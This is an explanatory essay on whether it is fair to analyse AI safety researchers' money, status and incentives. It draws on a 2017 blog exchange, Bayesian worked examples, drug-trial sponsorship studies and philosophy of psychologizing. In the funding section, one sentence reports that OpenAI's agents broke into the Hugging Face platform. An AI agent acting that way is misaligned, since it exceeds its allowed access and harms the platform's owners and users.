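# Is it legitimate to analyse researchers' status and incentives in technical AI safety debates?

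## What is the dispute about?

Technical AI safety researchers investigate whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and work to change the systems that do not. These researchers and the field's critics disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, how soon it will come and which experiments are worth running. They also attribute each other's opinions to incentives. For example, a researcher at an AI company who thinks the risks are manageable may be told that she believes this because she owns shares in the company, while a researcher at a charity who thinks the risks are grave may be told that he believes this because his salary depends on it.

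Some people in AI safety want less analysis of researchers' status and incentives. Status here means standing among peers, including credit, citations, invitations and the approval of senior people. These critics argue that such analysis distracts from technical evidence (experiments, measurements, proofs and arguments that others can check without trusting the author) and is unfair to opponents who sincerely hold their views. Others reply that money and status largely determine which experiments people fund, run and report, so a reader who ignores them will misread the technical evidence too.

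### The exchange of October 2017

The dispute is older than the current AI boom, and three essays from October 2017 already contain much of it. The first was "Know Thy Futurist" in Boston Review, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, about people who spend serious time forming theories of society's future. She sorted them by whether they believe in a singularity and whether they are worried. A singularity is a moment when technology improves so fast that it changes in kind.

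In her account, the believers who are not worried, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, are rich men from Silicon Valley and finance. She says they want to invest in the future and escape death, and assume that a system that works for them is a good system. Her worried believers include readers of LessWrong, a website that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky created, and the part of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum) that had turned from present suffering to the risk of human extinction. She finds them sympathetic but simplistic about current human problems. She sees people who praise technology without mentioning a singularity as a sales force for the very rich. She puts herself in the remaining group, which is worried about technology but unconvinced by the singularity, and describes it as mostly women, gay men and people of colour, with no money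 and not much influence.

O'Neil said openly that she wanted readers to understand the "motivations and backgrounds" of futurists, "however unscientifically", ahead of a political struggle over whose picture of the future should win. She also argued that people are being harmed now, by personality tests that reject qualified job applicants, risk scores that persuade judges to pass longer sentences, and insurers that charge people with low credit scores more. She made a substantive objection to the effective altruists as well, that suffering is hard to quantify and that their calculations rely on enormous powers of ten. But the essay gives no reason to think that a singularity will not happen.

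Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, criticised that gap in *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). His chief complaint was that O'Neil writes at length about each group's wealth, sex, race and supposed insecurities but says almost nothing about whether its beliefs are true. He summarised her reasoning as inferring that an opinion is wrong because the wrong sort of people hold it. O'Neil never states this argument herself, but she gives little other reason for rejecting the singularity.

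Alexander also objected to O'Neil's facts. He argued that her examples of singularity technologies, such as medical breakthroughs and the freezing of bodies, have little to do with a singularity as its believers define it. He also argued that the groups she describes are not the enemies she makes them out to be. People whose main interest was far-future AI had organised the Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI, and they invited leading experts on algorithmic bias and gave the subject a good deal of time. Alexander compared the supposed conflict to one between climatologists who study flooded cities and climatologists who study hurricanes. A study of futurists as a social group can describe them inaccurately, and one can object to that without taking a view on whether it is legitimate to discuss motives.

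The blogger Benjamin Hoffman replied to Alexander in *Defense against discourse*. He granted that O'Neil does not engage with the content of futurists' arguments and that this is a problem, but he thought she might have good reason. He wrote that OpenAI had announced a mission that practically every credible argument about AI risk counted against, so anyone who had used those arguments to predict what people would do about the risk would have predicted badly. Hoffman suspected that most people live among speakers who use abstract argument to build coalitions. Taking an argument at face value lets others exploit them, so it makes sense for them to ask first whether the speaker is a friend. He called this sad, and "almost a fully general defense against discourse". Still, he concluded that it has to be acceptable to examine the social context of arguments somewhere, and that an essay that does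 so openly is about the most honest place for it.

In the comments under his post, Hoffman clarified a distinction that the essay had not made clear. He wrote that the core arguments for worrying about AI safety are correct, but that much of their effect seems to have little to do with their content. The OpenAI example is therefore relevant to whether arguments predict conduct. It gives no reason to doubt the arguments, and Hoffman did not claim that it does.

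Another commenter, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, accepted for the sake of argument that one might study people's agendas instead of their reasoning, but denied that O'Neil had done so fairly. He pointed out that most of her discussion of LessWrong is about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Hoffman reread the essay and still found it basically fine, though he explained that by "good" he had meant good in comparison with Alexander's description. They disagreed about the quality of one piece of social analysis, and both could keep their positions while agreeing that such analysis is legitimate.

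### Who does the research, and who pays for it

Since 2017, part of what O'Neil treated as a pastime has become a profession. Technical safety researchers try to understand the internal computations of AI models (interpretability), train models to follow human intentions, test them for dangerous abilities, and design safeguards that would still work if a model acted against its operators. They work for four kinds of employer.

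AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers, who may hold equity that gains or loses value with the company. Universities reward publications, citations and grants. Nonprofits depend on donors. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute answer to ministers and also make grants to outside researchers.

Funders are harder to separate into groups than employers. Outside the companies, the largest funding comes from philanthropy, especially Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it said it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety work in 2026. Some nonprofits have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Resolution, a new alignment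 research organisation, started with only Coefficient Giving. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it promised salaries well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but said it would not match the equity that leading AI companies offer.

Company money also reaches researchers outside the companies. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in the AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research, according to the British government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Philanthropy also stands to gain if AI companies do well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the head of Coefficient Giving expects a surge of donations from AI wealth if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit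 that OpenAI brought in to investigate its own agents after they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Almost any opinion a safety researcher holds can be explained by money. If a company researcher plays down the risk, a critic can say they are protecting the share price, and if they play it up, that they are making the product sound powerful. If a nonprofit researcher exaggerates the risk, a critic can say they are appealing to donors who fund urgent causes, and if they go easy on the companies, that they expect future donations from the companies' shareholders. Each explanation might be true of some researchers, but the fact that it is easy to come up with is not evidence for it.

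### Terms of the debate

A *motive attribution* is a claim that a particular person holds or states a view because of money, career, status or loyalty. For example, suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads need replacing, and she says, "He only tells me that because he is behind on his rent." Her claim may be true, but she would need to know something about this mechanic to say so.

Suppose she learns instead that the garage pays its mechanics a share of every repair they sell, and she expects such garages to recommend more repairs than those that pay a flat wage. She is doing *incentive analysis*, the study of what a setting rewards. She doesn't need to make any claim about what any one mechanic intends. The pattern can appear without anyone cheating, because such a garage may attract and keep mechanics who are quicker to judge pads worn.

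The commission also gives the mechanic a *conflict of interest*, which is a secondary interest, such as pay or equity, that could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. He has one even when the brake pads are worn to the metal and he says so. Pointing out a conflict of interest describes someone's situation, but people often hear it as an accusation.

The other terms are mostly used as criticisms. A *circumstantial ad hominem* attacks a claim by pointing to the speaker's situation or interests, as when the driver tells a friend "the pads can't be worn, he sells pads". The *genetic fallacy* treats a belief's origin as proof that it is false. A brake manufacturer's leaflet is a weak authority, but the driver would commit this fallacy if she read in one that worn pads lengthen the stopping distance and concluded for that reason that they do not.

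*Bulverism* is C. S. Lewis's name for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be wrong. Lewis invented a founder for it, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovers it as a child in a passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints. Bulver's father has been arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies that he says so because he is a man. Her reply does not address his claim, which is true.

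Lewis allowed people to discuss the causes of a belief after they had shown it was mistaken, though those who accuse an opponent of "Bulverism", his word, often leave that out. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, he says that the only way to check a sum is to work through it yourself, and that once you have found the mistake you may go on to its psychological causes. He also disliked the Bulverist's double standard. In a line that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), the Bulverist tries to show that the other man has causes where "we have reasons".

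*Psychologizing* means rejecting the reasons a person sincerely gives for a belief and attributing the belief to another cause. For example, a man tells his sister that he has stopped eating meat because of how farms treat animals, and she replies that he really wants to impress his new girlfriend. Unlike Bulver's mother, she may agree with his view of farms, but she denies that he knows why he holds it. That may be why the remark stings even when she agrees with him. Whether she could ever be entitled to say it is both an ethical and a logical question.

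One essay can mix several of these. O'Neil remarks that cynics might suspect Elon Musk of warning about AI in order to sell his services later, which indirectly attributes a motive to him. A few paragraphs later, she says that people like her are scarce at data science institutes because their complaints do not suit the institutes' commercial goals. This is incentive analysis, and it could be right even if every institute director is sincere.

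### Three uses of incentive analysis

People put the study of incentives to three different purposes: to judge whether a claim is true, to decide how far to trust a report they cannot check, and to explain or change what a field works on. An invented sentence about a researcher at an AI laboratory can serve for all of them:

"Maya works on stopping chatbots from being rude, and calls it the most urgent problem in AI safety, because her company pays bonuses for research that goes into the product."

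Take truth. A critic who concludes from this sentence that rudeness is not the most urgent problem has made a mistake, since the company would pay the same bonus if Maya were right. To refute her he has to point to a more urgent problem and argue for it. (He might retreat to saying that the bonus makes her claim somewhat less probable, which is a more serious proposal and needs some arithmetic.)

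A researcher's incentives matter more when others have to take her word for a result. Suppose Maya adds that her method removed nine in ten rude answers in an internal test, and that the company keeps the data private. An outsider cannot rerun the test, so how much weight he gives her figure depends partly on whether someone in her position would have reported a failure. He can ask that without calling her a liar. If the company releases the model and the data, he can run the test himself, and her bonus matters much less.

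Suppose that forty people in Maya's department study rudeness and two study whether the model deceives its testers. The bonus may explain the split, even if all forty are sincere and Maya is right about what is urgent. Someone who would prefer a different split can ask the company to change the bonus without having to show that Maya is wrong.

This explanation needs its own evidence, such as whether the forty chose their topic before the bonus existed, and whether researchers at companies without such a bonus divide their time differently. Without that evidence, an account of a whole field is no better than gossip about one person, and it unfairly damages more people's reputations. Maya's sentence uses one "because" for both what she works on and what she says, which makes these questions easy to skip. The bonus might explain her choice of work but have nothing to do with her opinion.

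The 2017 essays have the same difficulty. Alexander was asking whether futurists' beliefs are true. Hoffman was mostly asking whom to trust when arguments are easy to produce, and O'Neil's stated subject was whose vision gets money and power. To address that subject, she had to describe the groups accurately, but she did not have to refute the singularity first. Near the end, however, she also says that for the average person there is no difference between the singularity as its believers imagine it and a world in which algorithms already shunt people to the losing side. Alexander replied that the average person would notice the difference, because a singularity that goes badly would kill them. O'Neil's claim is about the future, and nothing she says about the wealth or sex of futurists can support it.

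## Can a researcher's incentives bear on whether a claim is true?

The salary of the person who tests an AI model does not affect whether the model can help someone make a dangerous virus, so citing the salary cannot refute the test result.

Most people never see the test, though. They hear that a researcher ran one and found something, and how much they learn from this depends on whether she would have reported a different result if she had found one. If her incentives would have led her to announce a danger whatever the test showed, they learn nothing about the model from her announcement, but the danger may still be real.

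### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and a tester then says that it does. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often this tester would say so if the model had the ability, and how often he would say so if it did not. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The figures in this example are invented.

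Suppose a tester with no stake in the answer reports that a model has an ability for 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. If he tests 1,000 models and 200 have the ability, he makes 180 correct positive reports and 80 wrong ones, so 180 of 260, or 69%, are right. Odds give the same result more quickly, since prior odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%) are 9 to 4, or 69%.

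The tester might instead benefit from raising alarm, perhaps because he runs a charity and donations rise whenever he finds something frightening. Suppose he says yes for 95% of the dangerous models, but also for 60% of the harmless ones. Over the same thousand models, his yes is right 190 times and wrong 480 times, so hearing it should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 28%.

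An employee of the company that made the model has the opposite incentive, because a dangerous result would delay the launch. She says yes for half of the dangerous models and only 2% of the harmless ones. When she says yes, she is right 100 times out of 116, so the reader should raise their estimate that the model is dangerous to 86%. Her yes is a *statement against interest*, a claim that goes against the speaker's own interests and is therefore harder to explain by self-interest. Her warning is stronger evidence than anyone else's, even though she misses half of the dangerous models.

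| Tester | Says yes if the ability is there | Says yes if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Stake in alarm | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% | 3% |
| Stake in calm | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% | 11% |

The charity director's "no" is almost as informative as the disinterested tester's, because he had a strong incentive to find something. The employee's "no" is much weaker evidence. So it makes little sense to label a person biased and discount everything he says by the same amount.

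Even the director's yes raises the probability a little. At worst, his bias makes him say yes as often about harmless models as about dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the reader stays at 20%. His yes would lower her estimate only if he said it more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and a wish to raise alarm gives him no reason to do that. A reader who hears "he makes his living by saying so" may decide to ignore him, but she cannot conclude that the model is safe.

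This is easy to get wrong because learning about a motive can rightly lower an estimate a lot. A reader who thought the director was disinterested will have raised her estimate to 69%, and she should lower it to 28% when she finds out about the donations. She is only taking back trust she should not have given him, though the drop may feel like evidence of safety.

The arithmetic also depends on identifying someone's interests correctly. Critics sometimes say that company employees play up the risks to make the product sound powerful. If that were true of the employee here, her warning would no longer be against her interests, and she might belong in the same row as the charity director. Her warning would then take the reader to 28% instead of 86%. A warning is more clearly against someone's interests when they give up shares or a job to speak. With an ordinary employee, the reader would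 want to know how the company treats people who report dangers.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice can do when two experts disagree and she does not know enough to settle the matter herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people (including those who award credentials) think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thought track records might be the best evidence, and noted that a person's interests are often among the easier things to find out.

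Under Goldman's rule about interests, a novice is justified in trusting one expert more than a rival if she has excellent evidence that the rival is biased, no such evidence about the first expert, and no other reason to prefer either. Goldman's example of a biased expert is a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire for certain kinds of lawsuit. Her reputation depends on testifying strongly, which may make her opinions less accurate even if she is sincere.

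Disputes about AI risk seldom meet Goldman's conditions, because both sides usually have something at stake. Goldman acknowledged that both experts often have compromising interests, but said that the novice may still use the difference between those interests if it is large enough to matter. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, raised the harder case where all the experts may be biased, or nobody knows which of them are, and suggested that people are in this position often, if not most of the time.

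Examining only one side's incentives can badly distort a reader's conclusion. In the worked example, suppose the charity director says that the model has the dangerous ability and the company employee says that it does not. If the reader allows for both testers' stakes, the two reports nearly cancel out, and her probability that the model has the ability falls from 20% to 17%. If she discounts the director's report but treats the employee as disinterested, it falls to 4%. If she discounts the employee's report but treats the director as disinterested, it rises to 53%. These figures assume that the testers reached their judgements independently. The two reports are the same in each case, so the differences come from whose incentives she takes into account.

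Counting the experts on each side may not resolve this difficulty for her, as Goldman showed. Suppose one expert believes a claim, and a second tends to follow the first. The second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If he is equally likely to agree in both cases, he is what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector", and his agreement adds nothing, even if he follows the first expert only 80% or 40% of the time.

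If a second charity director with the same stake tests the model independently and also says yes, the reader can raise her confidence from 28% to 39%. If the second director has only read the first one's press release, the reader should stay at 28%, and twenty more directors who have read it make no difference. Agreement is similarly uninformative when a shared incentive leads people to make the same errors. Goldman worried about whole fields whose members habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding, because a novice then cannot use one member to correct another. That could be true of AI safety researchers, and equally of the people in AI companies who think the field exaggerates.

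### When the speaker stops mattering

*Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, considers what changes when a reader no longer has to take someone's word. In its example, Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and an equally surprising one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. With nothing else to go on, Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. Once both have made full and equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry has a minor advantage at best.

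Although a person's credentials add little once someone knows their whole argument, knowing the credentials does not make the argument irrelevant. If David and Ernie have equal credentials but David explains his claim in detail and Ernie makes several leaps of faith, Arthur should still prefer David's claim.

Yudkowsky explained the difference with a wet pavement. A sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If Arthur knows only that it is night, he should put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9%. If he knows that the sprinkler is on, he should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night. This is called *screening off*, and it happens here because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky argued that the truth of a claim similarly affects what experts believe through the evidence for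 it, so once Arthur has that evidence, an expert's belief in the claim adds nothing.

His essay is about authority, but its reasoning also applies to incentives. Suppose the tester in the worked example publishes everything about his experiment, and the reader can check it. She finds that such a result is nine times as likely if the model has the dangerous ability as if it does not. She should then raise her probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 69%, whether the disinterested tester, the charity director or the company employee ran the experiment. The best argument for keeping motives out of technical disputes is that when people can check the evidence, who gains from it no longer affects the answer.

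Yudkowsky did not think that people can do without authority altogether. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, which a reader can't learn from studying the argument alone. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions from thirty years of experience. He said he would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he had also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

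### What the reader does not see

Unpublished experiments are the most serious problem for screening off. Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests for an effect that does not exist, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If she publishes one positive test and not the other 19, a reader can check the published test line by line and find nothing wrong with it.

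Unpublished tests change what the reader should believe. Suppose, generously, that each test would certainly detect a real effect. A positive result from a single planned test is then 20 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not, which should raise the reader's belief from 20% to 83%. If the researcher ran 20 tests and was always going to publish a positive one, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.64, or about 1.6. However careful the published experiment was, it should raise her belief only to 28%, the same as the bare assertion of the charity director, who had a large stake.

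Yudkowsky's essay explains why with another example. If somebody rolls two dice out of sight, learning that one shows a six does not help you work out the other, unless you also know that they add up to seven, in which case the other must be a one. A published result is like the total, because it depends both on what is true and on what the researcher wanted to publish. Readers who learn that the researcher badly wanted the result have an explanation for it that does not require the effect to exist, so they should find it less convincing.

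The reader needs to know how many tests the researcher ran. If the researcher publishes that number along with all the results, the motive becomes irrelevant again. But researchers often do not publish it, so the reader has to guess, and can reasonably base that guess on how much the researcher stood to gain from a positive result. The same goes for an AI company that describes an internal test and keeps the data private, as Maya's did with rude answers, because the reader then has only a report, however technical it sounds.

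Some readers also have all the evidence and arguments but cannot judge them. Yudkowsky says that for someone without the technical ability, the arguments are "just impressive noises". Goldman suggests that such a person can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages to answer back, that is some sign that the first knows more. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. A politician who has to decide on a rule for AI models next month usually cannot judge the arguments directly, and neither can most researchers when the experiment falls outside their specialism.

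### Evidence from drug trials

All this assumes that interests distort reports. Medicine is a good place to check, because companies and public bodies often test similar treatments, and most published trials say who paid for them. Goldman cited a 1999 study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

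The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies with other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

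Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in every 100 independent studies find that a product works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 in every 100 sponsored ones do. The charity director in the worked example said yes 2.6 times as often as the disinterested tester, so he is far more biased than the average drug company in this review.

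Lundh and colleagues also compared the quality of sponsored and other studies, and found no difference on most of the usual checks, such as random assignment of patients to treatments and proper follow-up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A reader using a standard checklist would have missed most of the problem and might have preferred the sponsored studies.

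The review has important limits. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether sponsorship made any difference there. Nineteen papers reported the size of treatment effects, but in ways too different to combine. The literature search ended in 2015. More fundamentally, sponsored and independent trials may differ in more than who pays for them. If a company pays for large trials only of drugs that did well in small ones, it will get more favourable results without distorting anything.

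Newer work has the same difficulty. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 trials, all with some industry sponsorship. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding, and in 91% of trials with an industry author and 79% of those without one. Affiliation predicts the result here, but that does not show that affiliation caused it.

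A fairer method is to compare trials of the same treatment for the same condition. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), including Andreas Lundh, who led the Cochrane review, combined eight studies that did this in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, covering 2,725 trials. They used a ratio that equals 1 if commercially funded trials and other trials found the same benefit, and falls below 1 if the commercially funded trials found a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they could not rule out that funding makes no difference.

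The team had decided in advance to separate studies that recorded only who paid from those that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial. For payment alone, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). For likely influence, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. They said this needs confirmation. If it holds up, whether the company could shape the design or the report matters more to a reader than whether it paid for the trial.

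Other matched comparisons do not agree well with each other. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a larger project in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. It has gathered 4,936 trials, and about a fifth of the data gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). In heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link (a ratio of 1.01), but 88% of those trials had industry funding, so there were few others to compare them with.

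The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a larger effect and a good explanation for it. She studied trials of psychiatric drugs, because researchers with different sponsors have often compared exactly the same two drugs. For example, ScienceBlog reported that Effexor, made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three with other funding.

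Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports that, across the trials Oostrom collected, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Differences in trial length, dose and type of patient did not explain the gap. Most of it disappeared when she added unpublished trials. Companies had been more likely to publish trials with good results, a tendency that was much weaker among other funders. She could not explain the rest of the gap or rule out manipulation. No one knows how many unpublished trials were still missing from her data, and the trials were of psychiatric drugs, which may not be typical.

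As with the drawer of failed tests, each published trial could be honest and well run, and a reader who checked every one would still have had too high an opinion of the sponsors' drugs. Asking the researchers about their motives also seems to be a poor way to find the problem. The James Lind Library, a website about the history of fair tests in medicine, describes how An-Wen Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial plans from a Danish ethics committee with the later publications. Results were missing in a pattern that depended on their statistical significance, but the investigators denied having suppressed anything.

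Roig-Loscertales (2026) disputes that funding bias exists. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism, that industry influence does not meet Cochrane's own definition of a bias, and that people should stop stigmatising private research for its origin. Oostrom's work answers the first objection fairly directly, at least for psychiatric drugs. But the mechanism it identifies is selective publication, which reviewers already recognise as a problem in its own right, so it partly supports the second objection. Even if a company's money is not itself an error in a trial, it can still be a reason to ask what the company left out.

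Independent researchers have interests too, so they shouldn't be treated as the neutral standard. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared experiments that tested statins on animals with clogged arteries, and found larger benefits in those without industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that a university researcher gains from a striking result, while a company about to spend heavily on human trials wants to know whether the drug will fail. Yet the industry-sponsored papers were, if anything, more likely to recommend the drug in their conclusions (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). A reader who considered only commercial interests would have correctly predicted this difference in the conclusions, but would also have expected the industry-sponsored studies to measure larger benefits.

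### Does affiliation predict results in AI papers?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test for AI, which would count how often company and independent papers on the same system favour the company. Recent studies of industry's role in AI research measure influence and authorship instead. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that industry-funded papers are increasingly influential and mostly cite other industry-funded papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracks how many papers on language technology have at least one author from industry. A paper can have industry authors and many citations without favouring a company's product.

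The comparison would be harder for AI than for medicine. Effexor and Prozac stayed the same for decades while different groups tested them, but companies replace AI models within months. Two teams testing the same model may also use different instructions, tools and numbers of attempts, any of which could change what the model appears able to do. In a fair test, a company's own staff and outsiders would run the same evaluations on the same version of a model and record every attempt.

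Without such a test, the medical figures are a poor guide to how much to discount an AI company's claims. The ratio of 1.27 comes from studies of drugs and devices, and even there several matched comparisons found a small effect or none, while Oostrom found a large one for psychiatric drugs. The question of what researchers left unpublished still applies to AI, because selective reporting isn't specific to drug research. A company that reports a reassuring evaluation should be able to say how many it ran and who could have stopped it from publishing a worrying one, and a nonprofit that reports an alarming demonstration should be able to say how many attempts it took.

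## When is it fair to doubt the reasons an opponent gives?

A reader can ask a company how many evaluations it ran without doubting anyone's sincerity. But if a critic tells Maya, the invented researcher who works on rude chatbots, "You only think this is urgent because of the bonus," he is claiming that the reasons she gives for her view are not why she holds it. Philosophers disagree about when anyone is entitled to make such a claim about another person's mind.

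### Dismissing a sincere person's reasons

In *When to Psychologize?*, the philosopher A. K. Flowerree asks when you may act on a suspicion that someone's real reasons differ from the ones they sincerely give. In Flowerree's example, an old friend tells you over lunch that she supports a politician you despise, citing his policies on the economy, education and energy. When you bring up immigration and civil rights, she brushes them off, and you start to suspect that she really supports him because she is racist.

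She calls it *dismissive psychologizing* when you set aside the reasons a person gives because you think they are not the real ones. *Empathetic imagination* means tracing how someone came to hold reasons they really do hold, as when you think about the society a racist grandparent grew up in. You may still think the grandparent's reasons are terrible. A critic who wonders whether Maya cares about rudeness because her first job was answering customer complaints is using empathetic imagination and has not accused her of anything.

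Dismissive psychologizing ends in the judgement that the other person is in *bad faith*, a phrase Flowerree uses more broadly than most people do. For Flowerree, someone is in bad faith if the reason they give for their view is not what actually moves them, and they would reject an accurate account of what does. They need not be lying, since they may be self-deceived and completely sincere. Flowerree still thinks such a person is at fault, because anyone who joins an exchange of reasons takes on a responsibility to report their own correctly.

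Bad faith is total if the stated reason plays no part, and partial if it plays a part but carries less weight than the person says. In Flowerree's example of partial bad faith, Jim turns down a job candidate, Kimi, because she is aggressive and loud, then decides that Chad will fit in well because he is aggressive and loud. Kimi's manner affected Jim's decision, but it can't be his whole reason, since the same manner helped Chad. Flowerree supposes that Jim likes these traits in men and dislikes them in women, and would sincerely deny it.

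Critics can look for the same pattern in AI research. Suppose an outside test finds an AI company's model dangerous, and a researcher at the company dismisses the test because it used only 50 prompts. A month later she cites an internal test, also of 50 prompts, as evidence that the model is safe. Her first objection must rest on more than the number of prompts, but the comparison does not reveal what else. She may want the model to look safe, or she may know that the outsiders chose their prompts badly and have mentioned only the simplest complaint. A critic could learn more from how she treats small tests of other companies' models, or small internal tests with unfavourable results. Jim's case looks clearer only because Flowerree stipulates what he thinks of loud women. A colleague who saw only his two decisions would need to check whether the jobs were the same.

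Flowerree's main moral argument is that mistaken psychologizing silences people. Suppose someone gives a repugnant reason for keeping black people from voting. Others should rebut it, which gives his reason the little consideration it is due. If they psychologize him instead, they never consider his reason. She thinks you can wrong a sincere person in this way even silently. If you nodded along with an expert while disregarding everything he said, he could rightly feel insulted when he found out. The wrong is worse if you attribute a bad motive to someone, because you expose him to undeserved blame.

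Flowerree thinks it is sometimes acceptable to psychologize. Suppose your partner insists on a restaurant an hour away, and you know from long experience that her blood sugar is low and that she hasn't noticed. Offering her a granola bar seems fine, even if it infuriates her. But suppose Sarah tells her employee Brad that his work is poor, and he decides that she is just hormonal. Both blood sugar and hormones can affect someone's mood, so Flowerree distinguishes the cases by how reliable each judgement is. You have often been right about your partner, but people have a long history of wrongly dismissing women as hormonal.

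Flowerree's rule is that you may psychologize someone when you are in a position to know that they are in bad faith. She recognizes that "only when you know it" would be useless advice, because you can't know it without believing it, and believing it is already psychologizing them. In practice, you need evidence good enough for knowledge before you make the judgement. If you had such evidence and were still mistaken, you did something wrong but have an excuse, like someone who takes a colleague's lunch from the office fridge because another person mistakenly labelled it with the taker's name.

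By this standard, much of what people say about AI researchers' motives is unfair. Knowing only that a researcher owns shares in an AI company is far from enough to show that the shares, rather than her arguments, produced her opinion.

A reader needs much less evidence to lower her trust in a report. She can believe the charity director is sincere and still discount his alarming result because of the donations. Flowerree leaves open how much weight to give other people's reasons, so her rule does not forbid this. The reader can listen to the director, answer his arguments and ask for his data without taking his word for the result.

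The idea of partial bad faith causes more trouble. A researcher fits the definition if her career makes an argument seem even slightly stronger to her than it otherwise would, and she would deny this. Most researchers, and most of their critics, probably fit it at some time. That alone would hardly justify ignoring someone, so Flowerree needs to explain how large the gap between a person's stated and real reasons must be for the rule to apply, but does not.

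### What an accusation is supposed to achieve

In *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, Nicholas Smyth (2021) objects on different grounds. In his example, he sincerely advises a friend to seem mild and unambitious around her superiors, and someone who overhears says he is only giving this advice because he fears she will get the positions he wants. Smyth calls this *psychological debunking*, which means claiming that a belief or remark has hidden, suspect psychological causes.

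He thinks debunking hurts because it humiliates, which he defines as making someone lose social standing by some shared standard. He does not think that explaining a remark by its causes is insulting in itself. Smyth would have been pleased if the third person had said that his advice came from real concern and long experience of the company, and that is also a causal explanation. Since people have a duty not to humiliate others without good reason, a debunker needs a good reason to debunk.

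Smyth sets four conditions for debunking an opponent. The debunker must be reasonably sure of the causes and of his judgement that they are discreditable. His goal must be worth the humiliation, debunking must be an effective way of reaching it, and the side effects must not outweigh the benefit. Smyth thinks two goals can be good enough: helping the person reform and warning everyone else. But humiliated people usually become defensive, so a public accusation is a poor way to reform anyone, and a tentative suggestion from a trusted friend often works better. A warning works only if people trust whoever gives it. Smyth argues that habitual debunking destroys that trust, until debunkers persuade only those who already agreed with them.

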